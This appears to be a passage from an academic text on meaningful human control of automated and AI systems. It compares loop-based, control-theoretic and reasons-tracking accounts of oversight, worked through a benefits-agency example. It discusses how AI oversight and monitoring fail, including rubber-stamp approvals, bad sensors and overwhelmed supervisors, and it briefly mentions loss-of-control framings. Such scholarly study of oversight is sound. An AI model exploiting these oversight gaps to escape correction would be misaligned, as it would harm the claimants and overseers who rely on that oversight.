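The words "in" and "on" suggest that the difference is about how close a person is to the machine. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace this spatial picture with a causal one. For a person H and a decision process P, their two definitions amount to the following:

- H is in the loop of P if and only if P has no way of producing an effective decision without H's contribution.
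- H is on the loop of P if and only if P always produces a decision by default, but H could intervene to prevent, modify or override that decision or the process itself.

"By default" means unless someone outside the process intervenes. In both definitions, the condition must also be the reason H has the role. Baum and Laux compare the human in the loop to a gate, because the process cannot continue until the person acts. They compare the human on the loop to a switch, because the person can redirect a process that would otherwise run by itself.

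The word "effective" matters for routine approvals. If a decision cannot take effect without someone's signature, it depends causally on the signatory, even if they sign everything. If no signature is necessary, a supervisor who watches and does nothing makes no causal difference to that decision. Frankfurt's hidden intervener, who monitors a brain but never has to step in, is on the loop in this sense. Watching is still useful, because a good supervisor would have stopped the decision if it had been wrong.

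A supervisor who steps in is necessary for the resulting outcome, and in that case looks just like a human in the loop. The difference appears only across many cases, because a gatekeeper is necessary for every decision and a supervisor only for the ones they change.

Taken literally, the first definition does not handle shared approval. Suppose the benefits agency hires a second caseworker, and either of them can approve any flag. Neither is in the loop, because the process could reach a decision without that person, and neither is on the loop, because nothing happens by default. Applying the definition to the role of approver instead of a named individual fixes this, but it also means that a process can have a human in the loop even if no particular person is indispensable.

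### From approval to veto

Baum and Laux argue that moving from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale changes the human's causal role in kind, even though it looks like a small increase in automation. Suppose the human does nothing, perhaps because they are ill or the network is down. At level 5 the computer never acts, because it lacks approval, while at level 6 it acts once the veto period runs out. The human's contribution no longer produces the action, and they can only prevent it. No other step on the scale makes this change, although several change how much help the computer provides.

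A system with a gate can act only as fast as people approve its decisions, so when there is too much work, a backlog builds up that managers can see. With a switch, the excess decisions go ahead without anyone looking at them, which may be much harder to notice.

Whether it is safer to require human approval before a system acts depends on which default does more harm, acting or waiting. For example, claimants may be better off if a program makes emergency payments unless someone objects than if it waits for an overworked official to approve each one.

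### Supervision during, after and before the decision

Baum and Laux distinguish three ways of being on the loop. In the synchronous mode, a person can intervene before the individual decision takes effect. The usual example is an operator who watches a dashboard in real time. The mode also covers an agency that holds its decisions overnight and releases them only after someone has had a chance to stop them, which Baum and Laux call "synchronous with latency".

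In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews decisions after they have taken effect and corrects the system's future behaviour, for example by changing its settings or having it retrained. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who did this in a university statistics course. The tutors read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and had to comment on at least five each week. They could not correct an answer a student had already received. The lecturer used their comments to update the assistant only once in three months, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

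In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits, permissions or other conditions before the system acts. The person judges whether the range of decisions the system may make is narrow enough, instead of whether a given decision was acceptable. Baum and Laux distinguish this from ordinary design. They count a choice as design if nobody can revisit it during the system's life. Anticipatory supervision concerns a system already in service in a particular setting, and the person must be able to inspect the results and revise the conditions. Sheridan's planning, teaching and learning fit this broader view of supervision, which includes more than watching a screen.

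Synchronous supervision is the only mode that lets a supervisor change the current decision, since the other two change the process that produces decisions. Those two may be the only feasible modes when a system acts too quickly for anyone to follow. A later section considers the limits of anticipatory oversight.

### Which process?

One person can occupy several of these positions in the same machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm every lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks a route around traffic by itself, but the driver can override it, which puts the driver on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes too quickly for anyone to intervene. If the driver can adjust in advance how sensitive the brakes are or at what distance they engage, the driver still has anticipatory influence over braking.

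Whether there is a human in the loop of this car therefore depends on which process we mean, and if we define the process broadly enough, there is a human in the loop of almost anything. The car cannot set off until somebody enters a destination, so even a passenger who sleeps until they arrive is in the loop of the journey as a whole. Article 36 raised the same objection to the British promise of human control over weapons.

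We also have to say where the process begins. A bank cannot decide on a loan until someone applies for one, but nobody would say that applicants are in the loop of the bank's decisions. We can exclude them by treating the application as an input to the process instead of part of it. The definitions do not specify where this boundary lies, and a company that wants to advertise human involvement has a reason to draw it widely enough to include more people.

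### The caseworker's two positions

The caseworker is in the loop for suspending payments but not for flagging claimants, because the software flags them by itself. A manager can supervise the flagging asynchronously by reading a monthly report on wrong suspensions and having the software adjusted. If the manager also sets rules for the coming month, such as a ban on flagging anyone over 80, and revises them based on the results, that is anticipatory supervision.

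Now suppose the agency changes one rule, so that a suspension takes effect after an hour unless the caseworker vetoes it first. The caseworker moves from in the loop to on the loop. The supervision is synchronous because the veto comes before the suspension takes effect.

If flags arrive evenly through the day, the change may be hard to notice, because the caseworker can just about look at all 75 an hour by spending 48 seconds on each. But suppose the software sends all 600 at nine in the morning. By ten the caseworker has seen 75, and the other 525 suspensions take effect before anyone has looked at them. If the 30 wrong flags are spread evenly, about 26 of them are among those 525. On a day when the caseworker is ill, the new design suspends all 600 people, whereas the original would suspend nobody.

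The original design has a drawback too, because 570 justified suspensions have to wait when the caseworker is away. The two designs produce the same results if the caseworker approves everything under the first and vetoes nothing under the second.

### Two European provisions

Baum and Laux read two EU laws as calling for different loop models. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and they think this wording naturally reads as requiring a human in the loop. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems, and they argue that this calls for a human on the loop.

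Their argument rests on defining an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and intervene if necessary, in order to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Such an overseer must be able to correct a process from outside, without being a necessary part of each decision. Being on the loop is therefore necessary for oversight but not sufficient, since an untrained person with a stop button is also on the loop. Approving every decision does not by itself make someone an overseer either. A well-prepared supervisor under Article 14 may protect people better than a human who satisfies the wording of Article 22 by clicking "approve".

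This is partly a choice about how to use the word "oversight". Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the AI Act's own terms. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too readily), and override or disregard the system. A caseworker in the loop could do all of this, at least for the cases they handle.

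Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both approver and overseer but insist the roles are different. People who keep a process running may lack the critical distance to judge it. If nobody else is available, they suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level of the organisation, or designing the system to show where the approver's judgments differ from an independent benchmark. This seems to be the useful part of their claim. The agency cannot treat 600 approvals a day as oversight. It also needs someone who would notice that the software ignores hospital stays and has the authority to stop it.

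Where a decision begins and ends also matters in law. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A claimant might similarly argue that the agency makes its decision when the software flags them. If so, the caseworker's approval comes too late to count as having a human in the loop for that decision.

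### Information, competence, time and reasons

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air defence forces, concluded that warnings of an incoming nuclear attack were the result of a system malfunction. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen discuss his case in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), and stress that he understood the limits of the machine's analysis and had 30 minutes to decide. Another officer with the same causal role could have passed the warning on, and a description of the loop would be identical in both cases.

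Four of Sharkey's five conditions for meaningful human control concern things that a description of the human's position relative to the loop leaves out. The commander must know the situation at the target, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, and have time to deliberate. Only the fifth condition, a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack, concerns that position. It applies even at level 1, so Sharkey wants a human who must approve the attack before it begins and can still stop it afterwards.

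Baum and Laux address one of these gaps by distinguishing people who form their judgment independently of a system from people whose judgment has been shaped by using it. A judge who sees a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend can still weigh the case independently. An intensive-care doctor who has worked with a warning system for years may have learned to judge danger by the same signs the system uses, and so may miss the same cases. Both can have the authority to overrule the computer, but the judge is better placed to notice its mistakes.

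The caseworker has the authority to refuse a suspension but lacks the time and information to know when to use it. The process that suspends the woman in hospital also doesn't respond to reasons, since her excuse makes no difference to the result. It is therefore not under human control on the reasons-based account, although it would be on a loop model that treats an approval as sufficient.

### Checking the design

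One considerable advantage of loop models is that an auditor can check a person's position from the system's design. In the benefits agency, the auditor would look for any path from a flag to a suspension that avoids the caseworker. They could also leave a test case untouched, and if the payment stops, the caseworker is not a gate. Neither check requires the auditor to know what the caseworker was thinking, decide which moral reasons are relevant, or interpret a neural network. Tracking must also be demonstrable, but demonstrating it is much harder.

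Such a check can expose a misleading label. If requests for approval expire after an hour and the suspensions then take effect, the caseworker has a veto, even if the button on the screen says "approve". But a system with an "approve all" button that suspends 600 payments in one click would pass the same check, because the caseworker would still be in the loop.

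## Control theory and cybernetics: keeping a system within limits

In control theory, control means keeping chosen variables within chosen limits despite disturbances. A caseworker who presses "approve all" is in the loop, but what matters on this account is how many people wrongly lose their payments, and that number is the same as it would be without the caseworker.

The account comes from control engineering and from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in a 1948 book, and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out some of its general laws in the 1950s. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to people working with AI. They define controlling a situation as having enough influence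 on it that it develops, or stays, the way the controlling agent prefers, so influence counts as control only above a threshold.

### The parts of a feedback loop

An office heating system has all the parts of a feedback loop:

- The reference value is the target, for example 20°C.
- The controlled process is whatever the loop is supposed to regulate, here the temperature of the office.
- The sensor is a thermometer.
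- The controller is the thermostat, which compares the measurement with the reference value and determines how much heat to supply.
- The actuator is the heater, which supplies it.
- A disturbance is anything else that pushes the temperature away from the target, such as cold weather or an open window.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the basic rule for such a loop as

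u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t))

Here r(t) is the reference value, y(t) is the measurement, and u(t) is the controller's output. The gain K determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Suppose K is 4.5 kilowatts per degree, it is 0°C outside, and the office loses half a kilowatt for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. The temperature settles where the heat supplied equals the heat lost, so 4.5(20 − y) = 0.5y, which gives y = 18. The office stays two degrees below the target because under this rule the heater would shut off completely at 20°C. If the acceptable range is 18 to 22 degrees, the office is just within it.

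When it is −10°C outside, the office settles at 17°C, which is too cold. The heater must supply 13.5 kilowatts to hold even that temperature. If it can supply only 9 kilowatts, the temperature falls to 8°C, and no better control rule would make the office warmer.

A heater on a timer has no feedback, which engineers call open-loop control. It works only as long as conditions stay roughly as expected, because the timer keeps to its schedule even when someone opens a window. Feedback can also make things worse. If a microphone stands in front of its own loudspeaker, the sound gets louder each time it goes around the loop. This is positive feedback, whereas the thermostat uses negative feedback, which reduces the error.

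The benefits agency could build a loop around wrong suspensions, with a reference value of, say, at most five a day. A second team that re-examines a sample of cases could be the sensor, a manager the controller, and the manager's changes to the software or staffing the actuator. Claimants falling ill or moving house would be disturbances. But the agency may already have a loop with a different target, in which managers check whether the caseworker gets through all 600 flags. That loop can meet its target while 30 people a day lose money they are due.

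Flemisch and colleagues point out that whether a situation is good or bad depends on the controlling agent and its reference values. Control theory can therefore show whether the agent reaches its target, but not whether that target is the right one. A later section considers whether moral reasons could serve as reference values.

### Controllability and observability

Two things can go wrong even with a well-chosen target. The overseer may be unable to change the part of the system that matters, or unable to find out what state it is in. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave both problems an exact form for linear systems, which follow the equations

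x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)
y(t) = Cx(t)

The state x(t) is a list of n numbers that describes the system at time t. The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, B determines how the input u(t) affects it, and C determines what the sensors measure.

A system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some finite sequence of inputs leads from one to the other. It is observable if the measurements over a finite period, together with the known inputs, are enough to work out the starting state. Kalman's tests use the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions its columns or rows contain:

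- The system is controllable if and only if the matrix with columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B has rank n.
- The system is observable if and only if the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

Each higher power of A adds the effect an input has one step later. An input that cannot directly affect part of the state may still affect it later through the system's own dynamics.

Suppose two numbers describe the state of the benefits system: x₁, the number of people without a payment they are due, and x₂, the daily change in that number. Tomorrow's total is today's total plus today's change, and the daily change stays the same unless someone intervenes. This gives the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. If 60 people are affected and the total rises by 30 a day, the state goes from (60, 30) to (90, 30) to (120, 30).

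| Input or sensor | One step later | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = (0, 1) | AB = (1, 1) | 2 | Controllable |
| B = (1, 0) | AB = (1, 0) | 1 | Not controllable |
| C = (1, 0) | CA = (1, 1) | 2 | Observable |
| C = (0, 1) | CA = (0, 1) | 1 | Not observable |

With B = (0, 1), a manager can alter the daily change, for example by adjusting the software or assigning staff to restore payments. The manager can alter the total only through the daily change, which affects it a day later. An input of −120 turns the rise of 30 a day into a fall of 90, and the state becomes (90, −90). An input of +90 the next day brings it to (0, 0), with nobody affected and no further change.

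With B = (1, 0), an official can restore individual payments but cannot change what causes the errors. Restoring 30 payments a day stops the total from growing, but the official has to keep doing this indefinitely, because every day off adds another 30 people.

A sensor with C = (1, 0) shows the total. If it reads 60 one day and 90 the next, and nobody has intervened, the daily change must be 30, so two readings reveal the whole state. A sensor with C = (0, 1) shows only the daily change. If it reads 30 every day, the starting total could be 60 or 6,000, and no number of further readings will show which. Overseers who lack observability receive the same reports in situations that need very different responses.

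Neither property guarantees the other. A manager who can alter the daily change in a backlog, but sees only that change, could clear any backlog without knowing how large it is. An official who sees the total and can only restore individual payments knows exactly how fast the problem is growing but cannot remove its cause.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, describes a similar gap in the records AI systems keep. A bare log shows what a system did, when, and whether it had permission, but not whether a human could have intervened, which depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time at that moment. The entries would look the same either way, so protecting the log against tampering or adding more entries of the same kind would not help. The record also has to include who held authority and how long they had. Janssen argues this from the logic of the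 records. He has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of records, but has not reported results.

Kalman's tests assume a linear system with known matrices and no limit on the size of inputs. A rank of 2 shows that suitable inputs exist, but the agency might not have enough staff to turn a rise of 30 a day into a fall of 90. The tests can also be stricter than an overseer needs. Engineers can often accept an uncontrollable part of a system if it dies away by itself, though the daily change in this example does not.

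### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby's law concerns how many different responses a regulator has. He called the number of distinguishable possibilities "variety" and often measured it on a logarithmic scale. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so two possibilities amount to 1 bit, four to 2 bits and eight to 3 bits. The law is

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

The variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's responses. This form of the law rests on four assumptions:

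- There are finitely many disturbances and responses.
- The disturbance and the response together determine the outcome.
- The regulator always meets a given disturbance with the same response.
- If the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes differ.

To prove the law, suppose there are d disturbances and r responses. At least one response has to deal with d/r or more of the disturbances, and by the last assumption these all lead to different outcomes. There are therefore at least d/r outcomes, and taking logarithms completes the proof.

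Wang and colleagues omit the last assumption and present the law as a theorem that complete control requires a regulator with at least as much variety as its environment. That version is false, because a single response can produce the same outcome for several different disturbances. A roof, for example, protects the people inside from rain, hail and snow alike.

Suppose the agency's software makes four kinds of error. One claimant was in hospital, another never got the letter because it went to an old address, a third has the same name as someone else and the software merged their records, and a fourth attended but nobody recorded it. Each error needs a different remedy, but the caseworker can only approve or refuse the suspension. Four kinds of error are 2 bits of variety and two responses are 1 bit, so at least 1 bit remains in the outcomes. That means at least two different outcomes,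 only one of which can be the fully corrected case the agency wants. Refusing a suspension protects the claimant today, but the one who moved house will miss the next letter too, and the merged records will produce another flag.

The result depends on which outcomes the agency treats as different. If it cares only whether payments continue today, refusing has the same good outcome for all four errors, and the law no longer requires any variety to remain in the outcomes. People applying Ashby's law to an organisation first have to decide which differences matter, because the law doesn't specify them.

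The agency could give the caseworker four remedies, which would reduce the minimum to zero. Or it could prevent some errors. With reliable addresses and an automatic attendance record, only two kinds of error would remain, and two suitable responses could be enough. Giving a self-driving car a separate lane works the same way, since it reduces the variety the car has to deal with.

A person or system with enough responses may not use them all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, and effective variety, which is what it will do. A heater set never to run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety. A caseworker who has four remedies but always uses the same one has 2 bits of intrinsic variety and no effective variety, so both bits of disturbance remain in the outcomes.

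The same happens if the screen shows "missed appointment" for all four errors, because the caseworker can't match the remedy to the error. Wang and colleagues describe this limit in terms of information. If a disturbance carries more information than the channel to the regulator can transmit, the excess will affect the results, however good the regulator's decisions are. They therefore recommend checking the channel before trying to improve the decisions, which for the agency means improving the screen before retraining the caseworker.

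Variety also has a time dimension. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that measured the temperature once a year could not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater was. Janssen applies the point to one-off audits of AI agents, which keep producing new behaviour after the audit. He calls this application qualitative and does not claim to have proved it.

### The good regulator theorem

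In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby argued that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem is much narrower than this wording suggests, and it does not prove that overseers must understand the machines they oversee.

In the theorem, a system can be in various states with given probabilities. The regulator responds to each state, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is "good" if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimising their entropy. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied and evenly spread.

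Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that have different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already at least as common overall. The best regulators therefore produce only one outcome for each state. If several responses to a state have that outcome, the simplest of these regulators uses only one. Its response is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

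A list on the caseworker's wall could be a model in this sense. Its entries might be "if the claimant was in hospital, accept the excuse" and "if the letter went astray, correct the address". The list does not explain how the software works or predict what it will do next. If one response were best in every state, even "always do the same thing" would count as a model.

The theorem doesn't cover regulators that are merely adequate, and it doesn't show that having a model makes a regulator good. It also uses an unusual standard of goodness, the predictability of outcomes, which an agency would meet perfectly by suspending everyone's payments every day. To rule this out, we need to specify which outcomes are acceptable.

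Chin and colleagues cite the theorem to support a more demanding requirement, that a decision-maker's model capture everything necessary for control, including social structures and how the environment will react later. This requirement does not follow from the theorem, though it is good advice for anyone whose decisions change the conditions they will face next. Janssen applies the theorem more carefully, only to supervisors who sense, decide and can affect what happens next. This excludes an auditor who only evaluates the past.

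The theorem therefore gives little support to the tracing condition. A caseworker might follow the list perfectly without understanding the system's effects or realising that claimants could hold them to account.

### From thermostats to organisations

Chin and colleagues think that control in human affairs has to include choosing the goal, which a thermostat does not do. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people do not control the sunrise, even though it happens as they would wish, and lottery winners did not control the draw.

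Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets the goals from the system that achieves them, though the two may overlap. They list four requirements. The entity must be able to set and revise goals. The system needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, enough variety to deal with disturbances, and parts whose goals are compatible with those of the whole.

The last requirement becomes important when the parts are people. A delivery company can control its deliveries by setting routes and paying bonuses, without steering the trucks itself. If it gave its drivers stricter instructions, they would follow its plans more closely but be less able to deal with a closed road. Greater alignment often reduces variety in this way, so an organisation usually cannot maximise both.

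This definition makes control relative to a person or group and to a goal. The agency may be in control of its caseload but not of whether people receive the money they are due. People can also lose control without a machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, which could face more disturbances than they can handle even though no AI has taken charge of them. They also describe a person overseeing an assembly process that is too complex for them. The person is overwhelmed by the choices and does nothing, and the process continues without oversight. Chin and colleagues call this failure predictable because the mismatch between the person and the task exists from the start. The failure of a caseworker with 48 seconds per case is predictable for the same reason.

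Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" in their definition to the context and to whoever sets the goals, so an agency could claim to be in control by setting low goals, such as tolerating 30 wrong suspensions a day. Claimants would be unlikely to accept this, but the definition alone gives them no grounds to object.

Military control, like engineering control, involves a goal, information about the current state, and correction. Commanders check whether orders are on track and adjust the plan if the situation departs from the intended end state. They also limit a mission in advance by restricting its area and duration and by issuing rules of engagement. The main difference from engineering is that commanders work through authority over people, who can misunderstand or refuse an order, whereas a thermostat only switches a heater.

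Neither kind of control settles who should answer for harm. A missile that reaches its assigned target is under control in the engineer's sense, and the attack may also be going to plan. But the target may be a hospital, and several people may have helped choose it.

For Flemisch and colleagues, meaningful control must be effective and also have a positive sense for the people and organisations involved. They accept that a drug dealer may control an attack dog very effectively, but they reserve "meaningful" for cases like a police officer with a well-trained dog. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, by contrast, a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends.

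Flemisch and colleagues connect the two kinds of control with a bow-tie diagram, which engineers in the chemical industry developed to analyse accidents. A critical event is at the centre, with what led up to it on the left and its consequences on the right. Flemisch and colleagues place a person and a machine in the middle and surround them with larger layers, including organisations, societies and the planet. A failure at the centre may therefore result from a decision that an organisation made long before.

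Flemisch and colleagues also distinguish between direct and indirect control. A driver who watches the road and can react at any time has direct control. People who write rules of engagement have indirect control over later events, because they influence what others do but cannot react at the time. Small differences can grow over time in complex systems, so indirect control weakens the further ahead it reaches. Flemisch and colleagues expect that, beyond some point, most people would no longer call it control.

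Flemisch and colleagues hold people accountable only if they have enough ability, authority and freedom of action to control the situation. By this standard, it would be unfair to blame the caseworker just because their name is on the approval, since they cannot recognise the wrong suspensions. Flemisch and colleagues do not give a threshold for any of these factors. They treat meaningful human control as a cluster of conditions that need to be in balance, and call their diagram a "rough mindmap". People can use it to notice a missing condition, but not to determine whether a particular system is under meaningful human control.

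### Human oversight as a control loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies the feedback loop to people who oversee AI. The overseers monitor the system, assess risks against the goals of oversight, decide whether to act, intervene if necessary, and then monitor the effects. As in supervisory control, this loop surrounds another one, in which people and machines carry out the task.

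The main example is an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who uses the tool for a diagnosis works in the inner loop, and one who corrects its errors also oversees it in real time. A clinical safety officer watches for patterns across many scans, developers can retrain the tool, and compliance officers can enforce legal requirements. These slower loops matter because some problems, such as worse results for one group of patients, may be invisible in a single case.

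Ashby had a similar idea, which he called ultrastability. A fast loop keeps variables within limits under ordinary conditions, and a slower one rearranges the system if the fast loop keeps failing. In the benefits agency, the caseworker could deal with individual errors, while a manager would change the software if the same error kept coming back.

Gaube and colleagues list conditions that correspond roughly to observability and controllability. To monitor a system successfully, overseers need the relevant information to be available, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention has to be feasible in the time available and without unacceptable drawbacks. These conditions go well beyond Kalman's tests. For example, a tired person may overlook the sign of an error in data from which an ideal observer could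 work out the state of the system.

They measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, "approve all" has zero effectiveness, however many approvals the caseworker records. The severity of errors can matter as much as their number. Suppose the caseworker stops 10 of the 30 wrong suspensions. If those 10 would each have lasted one day and the other 20 last 60 days each, the caseworker has prevented a third of the wrong suspensions but only 10 of 1,210 days without money, or less than 1%.

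To measure a reduction, the agency also has to estimate what would have happened without oversight. It could do this by having a separate team examine a random sample of flags before the caseworker sees them. It should also count the harm that overseers cause, since people can override correct decisions. Gaube and colleagues recognise this in their most demanding form of effectiveness, which requires humans and AI together to do better than either would alone.

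So far, they have tested whether their framework is usable, but not whether it reduces harm. They turned it into a template for documenting oversight and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring case was useful because it revealed a risk that having two official overseers would make responsibility diffuse.

Reducing harm is also different from keeping it within limits. If the agency tolerates at most five wrong suspensions a day, a caseworker who brings the number down from 30 to 15 has prevented a lot of harm, but the system is still out of control by the agency's standard. On a day when the software makes no mistakes, even an excellent caseworker prevents no harm, although they would have caught any errors.

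## How tracking reasons differs from feedback control

A system that tracks reasons changes its behaviour as the relevant reasons change, much as a thermostat changes the heat as the weather changes. If these were the same ability, the tracking condition would be a special case of control theory with an unusual target. Advocates of the reasons-based account could then test for tracking with methods engineers already use.

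### The case for a single notion

The argument for treating the two as one has three premises:

1. A system tracks a reason if its behaviour would change as the reason changed.
2. A good feedback controller makes the process it controls depend on the reference value in this way.
3. Human moral reasons can serve as a reference value.

If all three are true, a good controller with human reasons as its reference value tracks those reasons.

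The first premise is close to how advocates describe tracking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, write that a system's behaviour should "co-vary" with human patterns of moral reasoning. But covariation isn't enough, because the behaviour also has to change in the direction the reason favours. A program that suspended payments only when claimants were in hospital would covary perfectly with hospital stays, even though a hospital stay is a reason to keep paying. This requirement is easy to add, and feedback control needs it too, because a thermostat with crossed wires would heat a room that was already too hot.

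The second premise holds within a controller's working range. In the earlier office example, turning the thermostat up from 20°C to 22°C would warm the room by 1.8°C, whereas a 10°C drop in the outdoor temperature would cool it by only 1°C. The room temperature therefore depends mainly on the target, while the heater's output changes with facts such as the outdoor temperature.

Such dependence can also exist without feedback. The agency could give its software a list of hospital admissions and have it skip everyone on the list. Suspensions would then depend on hospital stays, even though nothing would measure the results and correct them. Engineers call this feedforward control. A defender of the argument can accept this point and refer to control in general instead of feedback. The third premise is a more serious problem for the argument.

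### When the target is wrong

A simple controller compares a measurement with a target, but it does not represent whether the target is worth aiming at. When the measurement equals the target, the controller has nothing to correct, even if the target is a bad one.

Moral reasons also affect what the target should be. The agency might tolerate up to five wrong suspensions a day. In a very cold winter, people without their payments may be unable to heat their homes, which is a strong reason to tolerate fewer. A feedback loop that kept the number at five would still meet its target, but a system that tracked the reason would have to lower the limit.

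This worry arose within cybernetics. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that the purpose people put into a machine should be the one they really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory that reaches its programmed target of maximum productivity but bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learned strategy from war games might similarly reach its target by winning on points, but sacrifice the country's survival, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

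Wiener limited his warning to machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for people to stop them effectively once started. An owner who checked the factory every week would lose only a week's bottles. The owner needs a stop button and also needs to know when to press it. Wiener compared lacking this knowledge to locomotor ataxia, in which patients may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position.

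His remedy is therefore partly to give people better feedback, which fits control theory well. It works only if those people can recognise that the machine is serving the wrong purpose. The owner has to compare the target with the reasons for making bottles, since the factory's own loop does not.

### When the measurement misses the reason

A controller responds to what its sensors measure, which may not be what matters. Suppose the agency suspends 600 people's payments a day and aims to keep successful appeals below 2% of suspensions. Each day, 30 people wrongly lose their payments. Ten of them appeal and win, but the other 20 are ill and never appeal. Successful appeals are 1.7% of suspensions, so the agency meets its target. It would still meet the target if 100 ill people lost their payments instead of 20, because none of them would appeal. The agency controls the variable it measures,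 but its system does not track the reason for sparing ill claimants.

The target may even encourage the wrong remedy. If 16 appeals a day succeeded, the agency could get below the limit by preventing five of the errors, but it would get the same measurements by making the appeal form so long that five people gave up.

Control theory can explain this failure. The agency chose a bad sensor, so it controls successful appeals but not wrong suspensions. A team that examined a random sample of suspensions would find the ill claimants. The example therefore shows that a controller can fail to track a reason, not that every controller must. But somebody still has to decide that wrong suspensions matter more than successful appeals, and a loop built around appeals doesn't help them decide.

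Interviews with drivers show how a plausible measurement can fail to match people's reasons. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which requires driver supervision. They searched the transcripts for passages linking a driving task, such as braking, to safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want.

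Suryana and colleagues judged that the car had failed to track drivers' reasons in all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, and in 13 of the 54 where they felt safe. Some of these 13 passages came from drivers who felt safe because they were ready to take over, including one who kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. A manufacturer that adjusted its cars until drivers reported feeling safe might therefore stop before the cars tracked drivers' reasons. The numbers are small and depend on the researchers' interpretation of each passage. The study also covered only reasons for particular manoeuvres and operations, not moral reasons, which are probably harder to measure.

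### A loop without a person

A feedback loop does not have to include a human. The psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic planning (such as deciding where to go), tactical manoeuvres (such as overtaking) and operational control (such as steering and braking). Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take his model as typical of how engineers think about control. They interpret it to mean that an agent controls a car to the extent that the car responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations.

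They think this requires too little. A passenger who chooses a destination would have strategic control without understanding anything the car does on the way. The car's software could have operational control, even though it cannot be responsible for an accident. Chin and colleagues' definition is similarly broad, since it allows companies to be in control, and even AI systems if their behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed.

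A defender of the single notion can require the reference value to come from human reasons. This excludes the unwanted cases, but the requirement is not part of control theory. The controller would behave the same way if another program supplied the same numbers.

The tracing condition has no counterpart in a feedback loop either. An office heating system can work just as well after everyone who understood it has left the company, and no part of the loop represents anyone's awareness that others may hold them to account. Feedback control alone therefore cannot provide meaningful human control on the reasons-based account, though this does not show that it differs from tracking, because tracing is a separate condition.

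### Loops that revise targets

The best defence of the single notion is that targets don't have to stay fixed. Engineers often nest control loops, so that the output of an outer loop sets the target of an inner one. In the agency, a monthly review could lower the limit from five wrong suspensions a day to two in winter. It could also replace a bad measurement by ordering an audit of suspensions that nobody appealed.

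Chin and colleagues apply this idea to whole organisations. Operational goals serve tactical goals, which serve strategic ones. "Ideals" are above them all and can explain why the organisation wants the other goals. A retailer with disappointing profits might change its products, or it might revise a much higher goal by closing all its shops and selling only online.

This reply answers the objection that control theory can deal only with fixed targets, but the outer loop needs a target too. The monthly review lowers the limit if it aims to keep hardship among claimants low. If it aimed to keep staff costs low, it might raise the limit from five to 30. Both reviews could be excellent controllers, and control theory gives no grounds for preferring the first. Adding a yearly review of the monthly one would raise the same question about the yearly review's target.

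Wiener described a draughts-playing machine that illustrates the difficulty. It chose moves by weighting factors such as the mobility of its pieces. In an outer loop, it stopped playing from time to time and used the record of past games to work out which weights corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours, such machines could beat the people who had programmed them. The outer loop could revise the weight of every factor, but not the aim of winning. Wiener thought designers could add further levels, but that searching for the best policy across all levels was futile.

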